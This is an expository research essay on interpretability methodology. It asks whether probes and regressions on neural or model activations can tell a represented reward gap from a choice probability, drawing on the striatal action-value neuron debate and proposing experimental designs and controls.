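A probe's output can match its target whether the agent represents the value gap as reward or as log-odds, so an accurate probe doesn't show which one the agent uses. Suppose the earlier agents, with b = 5 and b = 30, each have a unit that holds the gap as reward. A logistic probe fitted to each agent's choices across many pairs of machines will multiply the unit's value by 5 in the first agent and by 30 in the second, so a gap of 0.6 in the first and a gap of 0.1 in the second both produce an output of 3. If the units hold log-odds instead, linear regressions fitted to the true gaps will divide by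 5 and 30 and output 0.6 and 0.1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of limit in general terms. It groups all reward functions that would produce the same data. Nothing computed from the data alone can distinguish between reward functions in the same group, so choices alone can't supply the missing unit of reward.

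Label noise also affects the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found smaller differences between scores in reward models trained on labels that show how annotators split than in those trained on labels that show only the winner. If a logistic probe can separate noiseless labels perfectly, the size of its output depends on the penalty or stopping point, as the size of a reward model's scores does.

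In WebShop, Luo and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to predict which of two products led to a higher average reward over 40 sampled continuations. They later had to estimate a separate factor to convert the probe's output into units of reward. Because they estimated this factor from the sampled rewards, it can't show that the model itself represents values on that scale.

The meaning of a successful readout also depends on what it was fitted to predict. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, researchers recorded from MT, a brain area that responds to visual motion. They fitted one logistic readout to the direction of the stimulus and another to the animal's choice, using the same neurons. For the choice readout, they used only trials in which the motion summed to zero, so that a net direction in the stimulus couldn't account for its success.

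### One comparison or two separate values

Researchers often fit a probe to the difference between two options' activations. If h1 and h2 are the activations and w is the list of weights, then:

w·(h1 − h2) = w·h1 − w·h2

Applying a linear probe to the difference between two options' activations always gives the same result as scoring each option separately and subtracting. The result therefore can't show whether the activations store a comparison or two separate values. For machines that pay 0.8 and 0.2, separate values give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the activations held only each option's advantage over the average of the two, the result would be 0.3 − (−0.3), which is also 0.6.

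Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, makes this point about a claim in the paper's own first version. The study uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Its data are pairs of conversations that differ only in the assistant's final reply, with a label for the reply that a person preferred. The first version reported that a linear probe on differences found the preferred reply far more often than a probe on single replies labelled them correctly, and concluded that the model stored preference mainly as a comparison. The third version withdraws that evidence and revises the accuracies sharply:

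| Readout | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the difference | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |
| Trained nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% |

The evaluator's initial test always presented the preferred reply first. It gets 94.9% right in that order but only 19.2% with the order reversed, because it had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Kirin now scores both orders.

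The linear probes had a different problem, which was overlap between the training and test sets. Each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference and its negative, and a random split often put one in each set. A probe that fits the training row gets the test row right automatically. Keeping both rows on the same side of the split fixes this. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mirrored rows to compare six methods of training on preferences, so its accuracies also depend on whether pairs were kept together.

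A third error made the results too low. The second version shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the replies differ. This made the two inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted all of those pairs as mistakes.

With these problems fixed, Kirin ranks the preferred reply higher in 60.8% of pairs using the single-reply probe's scores. The other probe reaches 61.5%, and the difference is not distinguishable from zero. This is expected from the identity, since the two probes differ only in how Kirin trained them.

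Nonlinear probes can in principle do better, because a network that receives both replies at once can compute something other than the difference between two scores. Kirin trained one such network and another that scores each reply separately. The first reached 65.6% and the second 64.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which Kirin counts as unresolved under a rule set before the test.

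Even if the first network had performed clearly better, that would not have shown that Ouro stores comparisons. The model processed each reply in a separate pass, so the activations for one reply couldn't depend on the other, and only the probe could compare them. In WebShop, both products appear in the same prompt, so the activations for the second may already reflect a comparison with the first. But Luo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the difference, and by the identity, its accuracy of about 80% is consistent with the activations containing such a comparison or not.

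## What did the dispute over action-value neurons show?

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with recordings of single neurons. In 2018, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein examined the analyses behind the then-prevailing view that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps animals learn from reward, represent action values. They found that these analyses also give positive results for neurons that carry only a choice probability, and even for neurons unrelated to the task. Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalyzing recordings from many brain areas.

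### How researchers identified action-value neurons

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose reward probabilities stay the same for a block of trials and then change. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated sessions of four blocks in random order. In two of the blocks, action 2 paid out half the time, while action 1 paid out with probability 0.1 in one block and 0.9 in the other. The remaining two blocks swapped the roles of the actions. A block ended once the learner had picked the better action more than 14 times in 20 consecutive trials.

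Researchers can't observe the values an animal assigns to the actions, so they estimate them by fitting a Q-learning model to its choices. In this simple version of Q-learning, only the chosen action's value changes after a trial, by a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward just received, and the softmax rule predicts the next choice. The fitted model supplies an estimate of Q1 and Q2 for every trial, and the researchers regress the neuron's spike counts on both:

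spike count = c0 + c1 × Q1 + c2 × Q2 + noise

Each coefficient has a *t-value*, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A t-value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level. The neuron's label depends on which coefficients pass:

| Significant coefficients | Label |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | Action value |
| Both, with the same sign | State |
| Both, with opposite signs | Policy |

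Prominent studies that used this method or similar ones reported that 10–40% of striatal neurons represent action values, depending on the significance threshold.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first tried the method on simulated neurons whose firing rate followed one of the two values. It labelled 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 9.5% expected by chance from two tests at the 5% level. It missed most of the others because spike counts are a noisy measure of firing rate.

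### Neurons that carry only a choice probability

They then replaced the Q-learner with the learner described earlier, which adjusts its log-odds directly and never computes an expected reward. The simulated neurons followed this learner's choice probability. One can still fit a Q-learning model to its choices and get estimates of Q1 and Q2. The regression on these estimates correctly labelled 14% of the neurons as policy neurons but wrongly labelled 38% as action-value neurons.

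The probability of choosing action 1 rises with Q1 and falls with Q2, so a policy neuron, which encodes that probability, should have coefficients of opposite sign on the two values. With noisy data, often only one coefficient reaches significance. Treating the nonsignificant coefficient as evidence of no relation then makes the policy neuron look like an action-value neuron. If each t-value averages 2 in size and their errors are independent, each coefficient reaches significance half the time, so both do in 25% of neurons and exactly one does in 50%. With a weaker signal, where each coefficient reaches significance only 20% of the time, both do in 4% of neurons and exactly one does in 32%. The ratio of neurons with one significant coefficient to neurons with two therefore rises from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1.

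Many studies add the animal's choice on each trial as a third predictor, which should absorb any policy signal. In the simulation, this reduced the error only from 38% to 36%. A single choice is a poor measure of the probability behind it, since an animal that goes left 70% of the time still goes right on many trials. Discarding every neuron correlated significantly with choice still left 24% mislabelled. Another group's method first tests whether the two values together predict the spikes, and only then examines the separate coefficients. It labelled 25% of the policy neurons correctly but mislabelled 12% as action-value neurons.

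### Neurons that drift

The method can also mislabel neurons that have no connection to the task. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rate takes a small random step after every trial. The standard analysis labelled 42% of these as action-value neurons, the same share as for the genuine ones.

This happens because learned values and drifting firing rates both change slowly, so over a few blocks they often correlate by chance. The significance test treats every trial as independent, which greatly overstates the evidence. Running the experiment for longer doesn't help, because with more trials a weaker correlation counts as significant. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the error rate didn't fall.

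The activity of real neurons drifts enough to cause the same error. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. They still classified as action-value neurons 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% in the basal ganglia of rats, which include the striatum. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

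A high R-squared offers no protection. In their published reply to reviewers, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein report that action values explained more of the variance in their drifting neurons than in their true action-value neurons. Held-out trials may not help either. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting cells over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated variable, such as which block the animal was in. The standard test was significant in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out trials, was also among the methods that produced false positives, since nearby trials can share the same drift. (A network with fixed weights doesn't drift between separate inputs, but its activations can drift over a long episode or during training.)

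Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein address drift with a permutation test. They regress a neuron's spike counts on the action values from many other sessions, which shows how large a t-value can get through drift alone. The neuron passes only if the t-value for its own session is more extreme than 95% of the t-values from the other sessions. In simulations, 29% of true action-value neurons passed, compared with about 10% of drifting neurons, which is the rate expected by chance.

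They applied the test to 214 neurons that Ito and Doya had recorded in the rat nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

This is strong evidence that drift produced most of the apparent action-value neurons in this dataset, but weaker evidence about the striatum in general. Ito and Doya had themselves reported relatively few action-value neurons in these areas. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein couldn't reanalyse the recordings from the dorsal striatum, where other studies had reported more, because the raw data weren't public. A reviewer objected that the permutation test misses about 70% of true action-value neurons in the simulation. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein replied that the standard method misses about 60%,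 and that a neuron that truly follows the task must correlate better with its own session than with others. They claim only that nobody had properly shown action values in the striatum, not that it lacks them.

### The sum-and-difference test

The permutation test can't tell an action-value neuron from a policy neuron, because both follow their own session. For that, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a different experiment:

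1. Mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial instead of using blocks. Each trial shows one of four colours, and each colour has its own pair of reward probabilities.
2. Let the animal finish learning. In the simulation they analysed only the last 200 of 400 trials.
3. Use the actual reward probabilities as predictors. The values estimated from behaviour still change slowly, even when the trials are mixed.
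4. Give the two actions' reward probabilities equal variance. The covariance of Q1 + Q2 with Q1 − Q2 is the variance of Q1 minus the variance of Q2, so equal variances make the sum and difference uncorrelated.
5. Regress the spike counts on both the sum and the difference, and label a neuron as an action-value neuron only if both coefficients are significant.

The four pairs from the original simulation already meet the fourth condition:

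| Reward probabilities | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A policy neuron should respond the same way to the first two pairs, because the difference is −0.4 in both. A neuron that follows Q1 should respond differently to them, because Q1 is 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Since Q1 is half the sum plus half the difference, such a neuron should correlate with both the sum and the difference.

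The test labelled 32% of true action-value neurons, 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons as action-value neurons. The 5% is expected, because a policy neuron easily passes on the difference and has a one-in-twenty chance of passing on the sum. Clearly more than 5% of a brain area's neurons must therefore pass before the result supports action values. The test improves on the old method by requiring two significant results instead of one significant and one non-significant result.

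The test still assumes that a neuron's response is a weighted sum of the two values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that it can't rule out, for example, a neuron that follows the ratio of the values. In the design above, Q1/Q2 averages 2.6 when the values sum to 0.6 and about 1.2 when they sum to 1.4. The ratio also depends on which value is larger, so a neuron that follows it could be mistaken for an action-value neuron.

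### The reply from Shin and colleagues

Shin and colleagues reanalysed their own earlier recordings, which came from 383 sessions with 27 rats choosing between two arms of a maze. The recordings covered three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus. To deal with drift, they compared each neuron's t-value with t-values from four kinds of substitute data:

- **Session permutation** takes the action values from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein do.
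- **Pseudosessions** take them from simulated sessions, in which a learning model fitted to the rat makes the choices.
- **Phase randomisation**, in two versions, keeps the real action values but scrambles the neuron's activity. It splits the activity into slow and fast waves and shifts each by a random amount, which preserves the strength of the drift but not its timing.

All four tests had about the expected 5% false-positive rate on simulated neurons unrelated to the task. In the real recordings, the pseudosession and phase-randomisation tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found somewhat fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

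Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials in all their studies, so the value sequences from any two sessions were either similar or nearly mirror images. A neuron that truly follows the value of the left arm will therefore also correlate, positively or negatively, with left-arm values from many other sessions, and its correlation with its own session may not stand out. They consider pseudosessions too strict for the same reason and prefer phase randomisation.

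The objection by Shin and colleagues is reasonable, but phase randomisation, the alternative they prefer, is one of the methods for which Harris found false-positive rates of up to 100%. The check by Shin and colleagues is reassuring only if real neurons drift like the simulated ones. The simulated neurons matched the real neurons' firing rates and the correlation between one trial and the next, but in their published replies to reviewers, they say that they tried and failed to reproduce the correlations over longer stretches of trials as well. The session-permutation result is therefore the most convincing. By Shin and colleagues' own argument, this test should miss real action-value neurons, but it still found more than expected by chance in several areas.

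Shin and colleagues then looked at how the neurons that responded to an individual action value also responded to the sum and the difference. The shares varied widely between rat brain areas:

| The neuron also responded to | Share of action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| The sum | 25.8–62.5% |
| The difference | 13.2–42.9% |
| Both | 6.3–25% |
| Neither | 0–22.7% |

Of the neurons that responded to the difference between the two values, 61.5–88.5% didn't respond significantly to either individual value. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas carry a mixture of action-value, policy and state-value signals, with weights that vary continuously from neuron to neuron. In the rats, signals for the sum of the values were stronger overall than signals for the difference, which is hard to explain if the neurons carry only policy signals.

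These shares aren't comparable with the 5% benchmark, which is a share of all the neurons tested. The rat experiment is also poorly suited to the sum-and-difference test, because both of its pairs of reward probabilities (0.72 and 0.12, and 0.63 and 0.21) add up to 0.84. The sum in the regression therefore varied only because the estimated values rose and fell with recent choices and rewards. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn that such fluctuations can make a policy neuron appear to correlate with the sum.

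Shin and colleagues also analysed recordings from monkeys, which avoid this problem. Three monkeys chose between a small and a large amount of juice, and the number of yellow disks around each target showed how long they would have to wait for it. The values changed at random from trial to trial, and the large reward appeared equally often on each side. The mixture of signals was similar to that in the rats, although in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex the signal for the difference was stronger than the signal for the sum.

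One reviewer doubted that it makes sense to ask which of these variables a neuron "really" represents. A firing rate of 2 × Q1 also equals the sum of the two values plus their difference, so a regression on the two values fits as well as one on their sum and difference. *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?* argues more generally that neurons' responses aren't enough to determine what the neurons do.

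Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also require an action-value neuron to follow an action's value even when the animal doesn't take that action. In the monkey study *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, a typical neuron fired more for a more valuable object only if the monkey was about to choose it, so such a neuron would fail this requirement. Other researchers still report action values in the striatum. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* finds that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to generate them.

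### The value gap as a stand-in for policy

Both sides use the value gap as a substitute for the choice probability. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulate policy neurons that follow the choice probability, but in their discussion they define a pure policy neuron as one that follows the value gap, Q1 − Q2. Shin and colleagues call this gap a "proxy" for policy.

The sum-and-difference test can't separate the value gap from the choice probability, because the gap in its four pairs of reward probabilities is always the same size, either 0.4 or −0.4. With b = 2.5, as in the simulated Q-learner, the log-odds are 1 or −1 and the choice probability is 0.73 or 0.27. With only two cases, the gap, the log-odds, the choice probability and the ordering of the values are all linear functions of one another, so a neuron that carries any of them gets the label "policy".

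The rat experiment has only two sizes of value gap, 0.60 and 0.42. With b = 2.5, these give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.74 of choosing the better arm. Across the four kinds of block, the correlation between gap and choice probability is above 0.999, so the experiment can hardly separate the two.

A reviewer of Shin and colleagues' paper objected to calling the difference a policy, since a neuron could carry a comparison that is still "in units of value". Shin and colleagues agreed that the relation between the difference and policy is nonlinear, and that simple linear regression can't adequately sort individual neurons into these types. They shortened the section but kept it as a rebuttal to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein.

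A reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggested a design that would separate the value gap from the choice probability. Suppose an animal chooses according to the ratio of the values, and picks an option 80% of the time when it is worth four times as much as the other. Then options worth 8 and 2 give the same choice probability as options worth 4 and 1, but the gaps are 6 and 3. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein replied that their own design makes much the same comparison, between the pairs 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.5 and 0.9. But the gap is 0.4 in both pairs. They also assume, as Q-learning does, that the choice probability depends only on the gap. If that is true and b is constant, no two pairs can have the same choice probability and different gaps.

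## Which experimental designs separate the two?

A design can separate the value gap from the choice probability only if something besides the gap affects the choice, such as the amount of evidence, the unit of reward, or a habit of picking one side. The sum-and-difference test varies none of these, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that it cannot support or refute the idea that the brain computes each action's probability of being the best.

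Simulating an agent for each hypothesis helps identify the conditions in which their predictions differ most, which aren't always obvious. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) reports such a search for models of how people choose among three slot machines. The best reward probabilities were roughly 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block of trials and 1, 1 and 0 in the other, which is far more extreme than experimenters normally use. When two machines always pay, choices between them show whether an agent tends to repeat its last choice, which random rewards would obscure. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in neuroscience, where neurons might encode either the current evidence alone or that evidence combined with prior beliefs. These are the same if the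 prior is flat, just as the gap and the log-odds differ only by a constant factor if b is constant.

### Vary the evidence at a fixed gap

Suppose a model sees the past results of two slot machines and then picks one. The first has paid out on 7 of 10 pulls and the second on 3 of 10, so the observed gap is 0.4. After n pulls, the standard deviation of an observed success rate p is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.145 for each machine and 0.205 for the gap between them. The formula for bell-shaped beliefs then gives a probability of Φ(0.4/0.205), or about 0.975, that the first machine is better.

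If the machines have instead paid out on 114 and 95 of 190 pulls, the gap is only 0.1. But there is much more evidence, and Φ(0.1/0.051) is also about 0.975. Adding the other two combinations of gap and number of pulls gives four cells:

| Payouts | Gap | Probability of being better | Gap probe, if activations hold only the probability | Probability probe, if activations hold only the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
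| 7/10 and 3/10 | 0.4 | 0.975 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 114/190 and 95/190 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 6/10 and 5/10 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 133/190 and 57/190 | 0.4 | nearly 1 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

If the activations hold the quantity that a probe is meant to predict, the probe should reproduce the second or third column. The last two columns show the best linear predictions if the activations hold only the other quantity, given equal numbers of cases in each cell. When only the probability is available, a gap probe makes the same prediction for the first two rows, and its R-squared is 0.37. The R-squared was 0.95 with evenly spread gaps and b = 5, so this design is a much stronger test.

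The third column describes a belief, which may differ from the model's choice probability. A Thompson sampler chooses the first machine with exactly those probabilities, but a softmax agent with b = 5 that ignores uncertainty chooses it with probability 0.88 when the gap is 0.4 and 0.62 when the gap is 0.1, however many pulls it has seen. Researchers therefore need to measure the model's choice probability in every cell. If the choice probability depends only on the gap, the four cells still separate the gap from the belief, but not from the choice probability.

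A model may also discount small samples. An agent that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely expects a gap of 0.33 after 7/10 and 3/10, and 0.40 after 133/190 and 57/190. In the other two cells it expects 0.08 and 0.10. So a gap probe's output may be somewhat lower with ten pulls even if it reads the gap.

A model that does this task well probably has the information needed to compute both quantities. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) trains networks on two slot machines and notes that the best strategy requires only four numbers, the count of pulls and the count of rewards for each machine. The value gap and the probability that one machine is better can both be computed from these counts. A flexible probe could compute either one itself, so the test is informative only with a simple probe.

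### Multiply every reward by a constant

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies every gap by 10. What happens to the choice probability depends on how the agent chooses:

| Agent | Log-odds at a gap of 0.1 | Log-odds after multiplying rewards by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with b fixed at 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Optimal policy with an entropy bonus, a = 0.2, with a also multiplied by 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling, both standard deviations 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
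| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't separate the two for the softmax agent, because its log-odds grow in proportion to the gap. It does separate them for the Thompson sampler, because the uncertainty about each reward grows by the same factor as the gap, so the choice probabilities stay the same. For the entropy-bonus agent, the weight on the bonus, a, also has to be multiplied by 10. The whole objective is then 10 times as large, which leaves the best policy unchanged even though the gap has grown.

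Training a single network with a cue that shows whether rewards are currently small or 10 times as large is better than training two networks separately. Separate networks would be hard to compare, since each could store the same quantity along a different direction. In the single network, a gap probe's output should be 10 times as large when rewards are large if the activations hold the gap, and should stay the same if they hold the log-odds.

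But the activations will almost certainly also contain the cue, and a probe could use both. A linear probe can add the cue to the log-odds but can't multiply them, so it must use one slope for both conditions. The correct slope is 1 in one condition and 10 in the other, and the best compromise is 5.5. If gaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, this gives an R-squared of 5.5² / 50.5, or 0.60, where 50.5 is the average of 1² and 10². A score well above 0.60 would therefore show that the activations contain more than the log-odds and a separate cue.

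If the probe's output does not grow, the result is harder to interpret. Many training programs divide rewards or advantages by their typical size, which removes the constant before it reaches the network. A model might also store each value relative to the largest reward on offer. The probe's output would then stay the same even though the stored quantity is not a choice probability.

### Test cases where the choice is already certain

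With b = 10, gaps of 0.7 and 1 are both in the saturated range, with choice probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.99995. Suppose researchers fit a gap probe to gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1 and apply it unchanged to cases with gaps between 0.7 and 1. The probe's output should rise from 0.7 to 1 if the activations hold the gap, but stay at about 0.60 if they hold only the choice probability.

Fitting a new probe to only the saturated cases would spoil the test. The choice probability still rises slightly with the gap in these cases, and a probe with very large weights can magnify those small increases. Without noise, such a probe would reach an R-squared of 0.88 on these cases using the choice probability alone.

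Beliefs about which option is better also saturate. Suppose one pair of machines has paid out on 171 and 19 of 190 pulls each, and another pair on 133 and 57. The gap in payout rate is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, but in both pairs the probability that the machine with more payouts is better is practically 1.

Saturated cases can show that a probe reads more than the choice probability or the ordering. But the log-odds rise with the gap, from 7 to 10 over the same range, so researchers need one of the other designs to show that the extra information is in units of reward rather than log-odds.

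### Match cases on the model's own log-odds

A more direct test is to group cases by the difference between the model's two output scores (the log-odds) and compare cases only within each group. If activations still vary with the gap within a group, they contain information that the log-odds don't. The groups should be narrow, but with b = 5, even a group that spans 0.5 in log-odds spans 0.1 in the gap, so researchers should also include the exact log-odds as a predictor within each group.

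It also matters what makes the gap vary within a group. Suppose an agent's log-odds are 5 × gap + habit. Log-odds of 3 could then come from a gap of 0.6 and no habit, or from a gap of 0.4 and a habit worth 1. These cases have the same choice probability and different gaps, but if the activations hold the log-odds and the habit separately, a linear probe can subtract the habit from the log-odds and divide by 5. The probe would then recover the gap exactly, even though the model never represents it. Varying the inverse temperature or the amount of evidence avoids this particular problem, because the probe would have to multiply or divide two stored quantities.

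*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful model for this test. It studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from simple random processes. One process it describes repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who has just seen 0 then 1 knows the next symbol is random. An observer who has just seen 1 then 0 knows the next symbol isn't random, but can't tell whether it will be 0 or 1. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal probability, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the sequence.

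A more complicated process generates two random bits, then a third that depends on both. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a trained transformer's activations to the correct beliefs, then compared distances between pairs of states. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, but distances between next-symbol predictions with an R-squared of only 0.31. This is good evidence that activations can hold distinctions that the current output doesn't show, although comparing only states with identical predictions would be a stricter test.

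The beliefs were missing from the last layer, and Shai and colleagues could recover them only by combining activations from all layers. A search for the value gap should therefore cover earlier layers and combinations of layers. Keeping these distinctions also helps the transformer predict later symbols. In a one-off choice between two machines, the model doesn't need the gap after choosing, so it may discard it. The gap would remain useful in a task where the model later decides whether to pay a fee to switch machines.

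### Fit a probe in one condition and test it in another

A probe fitted separately in each condition can learn a different conversion factor for each. Applying one probe to a new condition without refitting prevents this. For example, researchers could fit a gap probe to machines with 10 pulls each and test it on machines with 190.

If the activations hold the gap, the probe should output 0.1 for payouts of 114/190 and 95/190. If they instead hold the gap divided by its uncertainty (the number inside Φ in the formula), the probe will output about 0.4, because that ratio is almost the same as for 7/10 and 3/10, where the correct answer was 0.4. Its outputs for other pairs with 190 pulls will also be about four times too large.

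These outputs would still correlate almost perfectly with the true gaps, so researchers need to report the slope between output and gap, or the average error in units of reward, instead of a correlation. They should also fit a probe for the probability of being better and transfer it in the same way. If both probes fail, the activations may have shifted for another reason, such as a longer input, and the test provides little evidence about either quantity.

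*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the procedure across time. The study trained a classifier to predict an agent's choice from its activations at the moment of response, then applied the classifier unchanged to every other moment of the trial. The classifier's output is the log-odds of that choice given the activations. This tests whether the choice signal keeps the same format over time, but it doesn't compare that signal with a value gap.

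### Sampling temperature and the output layer

Changing a language model's *sampling temperature* can't show whether a probe reads the value gap or the choice probability, because for the same input the model's hidden states are identical at every temperature. The temperature T divides the output scores before the softmax, after the model has computed all its hidden states. This changes the choice probability but not the gap. For example, a score difference of 3 gives a choice probability of 0.95 at T = 1, 0.82 at T = 2 and 0.998 at T = 0.5.

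A probe on the hidden states must then give the same output at all three temperatures, whatever it reads, so identical outputs are not evidence that it reads a value gap. If the model writes several words before choosing, a higher temperature can change those words, and the later hidden states then differ because the input differs. Researchers can remove this effect by supplying the same text each time. To vary the inverse temperature inside the model, they have to change its training or the information in its prompt.

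The output layer creates the opposite problem. A linear probe can always read the log-odds from the last hidden layer, so it can also predict, to some extent, any value gap that correlates with them. Researchers should therefore use the difference between the two output scores as a baseline in every experiment and, as in conditional probing, measure how much adding the activations improves prediction of the gap.

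This problem can extend to earlier layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output weights to intermediate hidden states and shows that these states already resemble next-word predictions. It also matters where in the text activations are recorded. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a model weighing several candidates in its written reasoning writes their names, and the hidden state just before a name must contain what is needed to produce it. A probe that predicts the final answer may only be detecting the next word. Recording activations after the model has read both options, but before it is about to name one, makes this less likely.

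In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used output probabilities as a baseline for a related quantity, the confidence that the language model Gemma 3 27B stated in its answers to trivia questions. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break after the answer explained 38.0%. The activations clearly hold information that these measures miss. The baseline can be stricter when there are two options of one word each, because the difference between their output scores gives the log-odds exactly.

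### Controls

*Shuffled targets* show how well a probe scores when its targets are unrelated to the inputs. When Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned beliefs to inputs, their linear map placed every point near the centre. A test for a value gap should shuffle gaps only among cases with similar choice log-odds. Shuffling across all cases would also destroy the link between the gap and the choice probability, so a probe that reads only the probability would easily beat the shuffled version.

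*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which tests whether reinforcement-learning agents keep track of a hidden state, uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common state as a baseline. It reports how much of the distance between that baseline and perfect accuracy each probe covers. If the baseline is 60%, a probe with 80% accuracy covers half the distance. The study also fits probes on random play, because an agent's own behaviour affects which states it visits. A good agent may rarely reach states where its preferred option is much worse, which would leave out part of the range of gaps.

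An *input-only baseline* predicts the target without using the model's activations. If a prompt states success rates of 70% and 30%, the gap is just the difference between two numbers in the input, and a probe may find only a copy of them. Listing the individual wins and losses in random order would require more computation from the model. Luo and colleagues compared their grid-map probe with a baseline that used the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The probe also ranked moves correctly where this distance was misleading because the agent had to take a detour. For the online shop, the baseline was how closely a product's wording matched the request, which was a strong predictor on its own.

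Removing or randomising the rewards is another way to find out which signals come from the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave the language model Llama records of past actions and rewards, and included control prompts with randomised rewards or no rewards. A signal that stays just as strong without meaningful rewards can't be a value learned from those rewards.

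The held-out cases should differ from the training cases in more than small details. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied phrases such as "men and women" in eight languages and kept all translations of a phrase on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a phrase from another language. In a slot-machine experiment, holding out entire combinations of payouts and pulls would serve the same purpose.

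Finally, matching on log-odds discards much of the data. If the correlation between the gap and a fixed probe's output within groups is 0.2, researchers need nearly 200 independent cases to detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.1, they need nearly 800. Prompts that differ only in a name or the order of two sentences don't count as independent.

### The closest existing experiments

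A limited literature search found no study that fully crosses the value gap with the choice probability in an artificial network, though several include part of that design. Luo and colleagues use probes to test how well activations rank actions, but they don't test whether activations distinguish value gaps of different sizes when the choice probability is the same. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) reports that an agent's internal representations predict the difference between two items' values better than chance, but a choice-probability signal could also produce that result.

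Yang and colleagues counted how often the two orders of each phrase appear in large collections of text. They used the relative frequency to measure the strength of the preference for one order, and the total count to measure how much evidence supports it. Their probe predicts only the strength, so crossing the two measures would require comparing equally strong preferences with different totals. Even then, the strength would be a frequency of use, not a value gap.

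*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers the values of grid positions from moves chosen by the language model gpt-oss-20b, assuming a softmax rule with the inverse temperature fixed at 1. Differences between the inferred values are therefore log-odds by definition. The model generated its moves at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which can change the scale of these values without changing the hidden states for a given input.

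*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) comes close to the required manipulation with language models, but measures only their choices. It presents gambles either as stated probabilities or as histories of 20 or 100 payoffs, so the same gamble comes with different amounts of evidence. Its three basic gambles also vary in the size of the payoffs and in how close the options are in expected value, but three are too few to fully cross these two factors, since even two levels of each would require four gambles.

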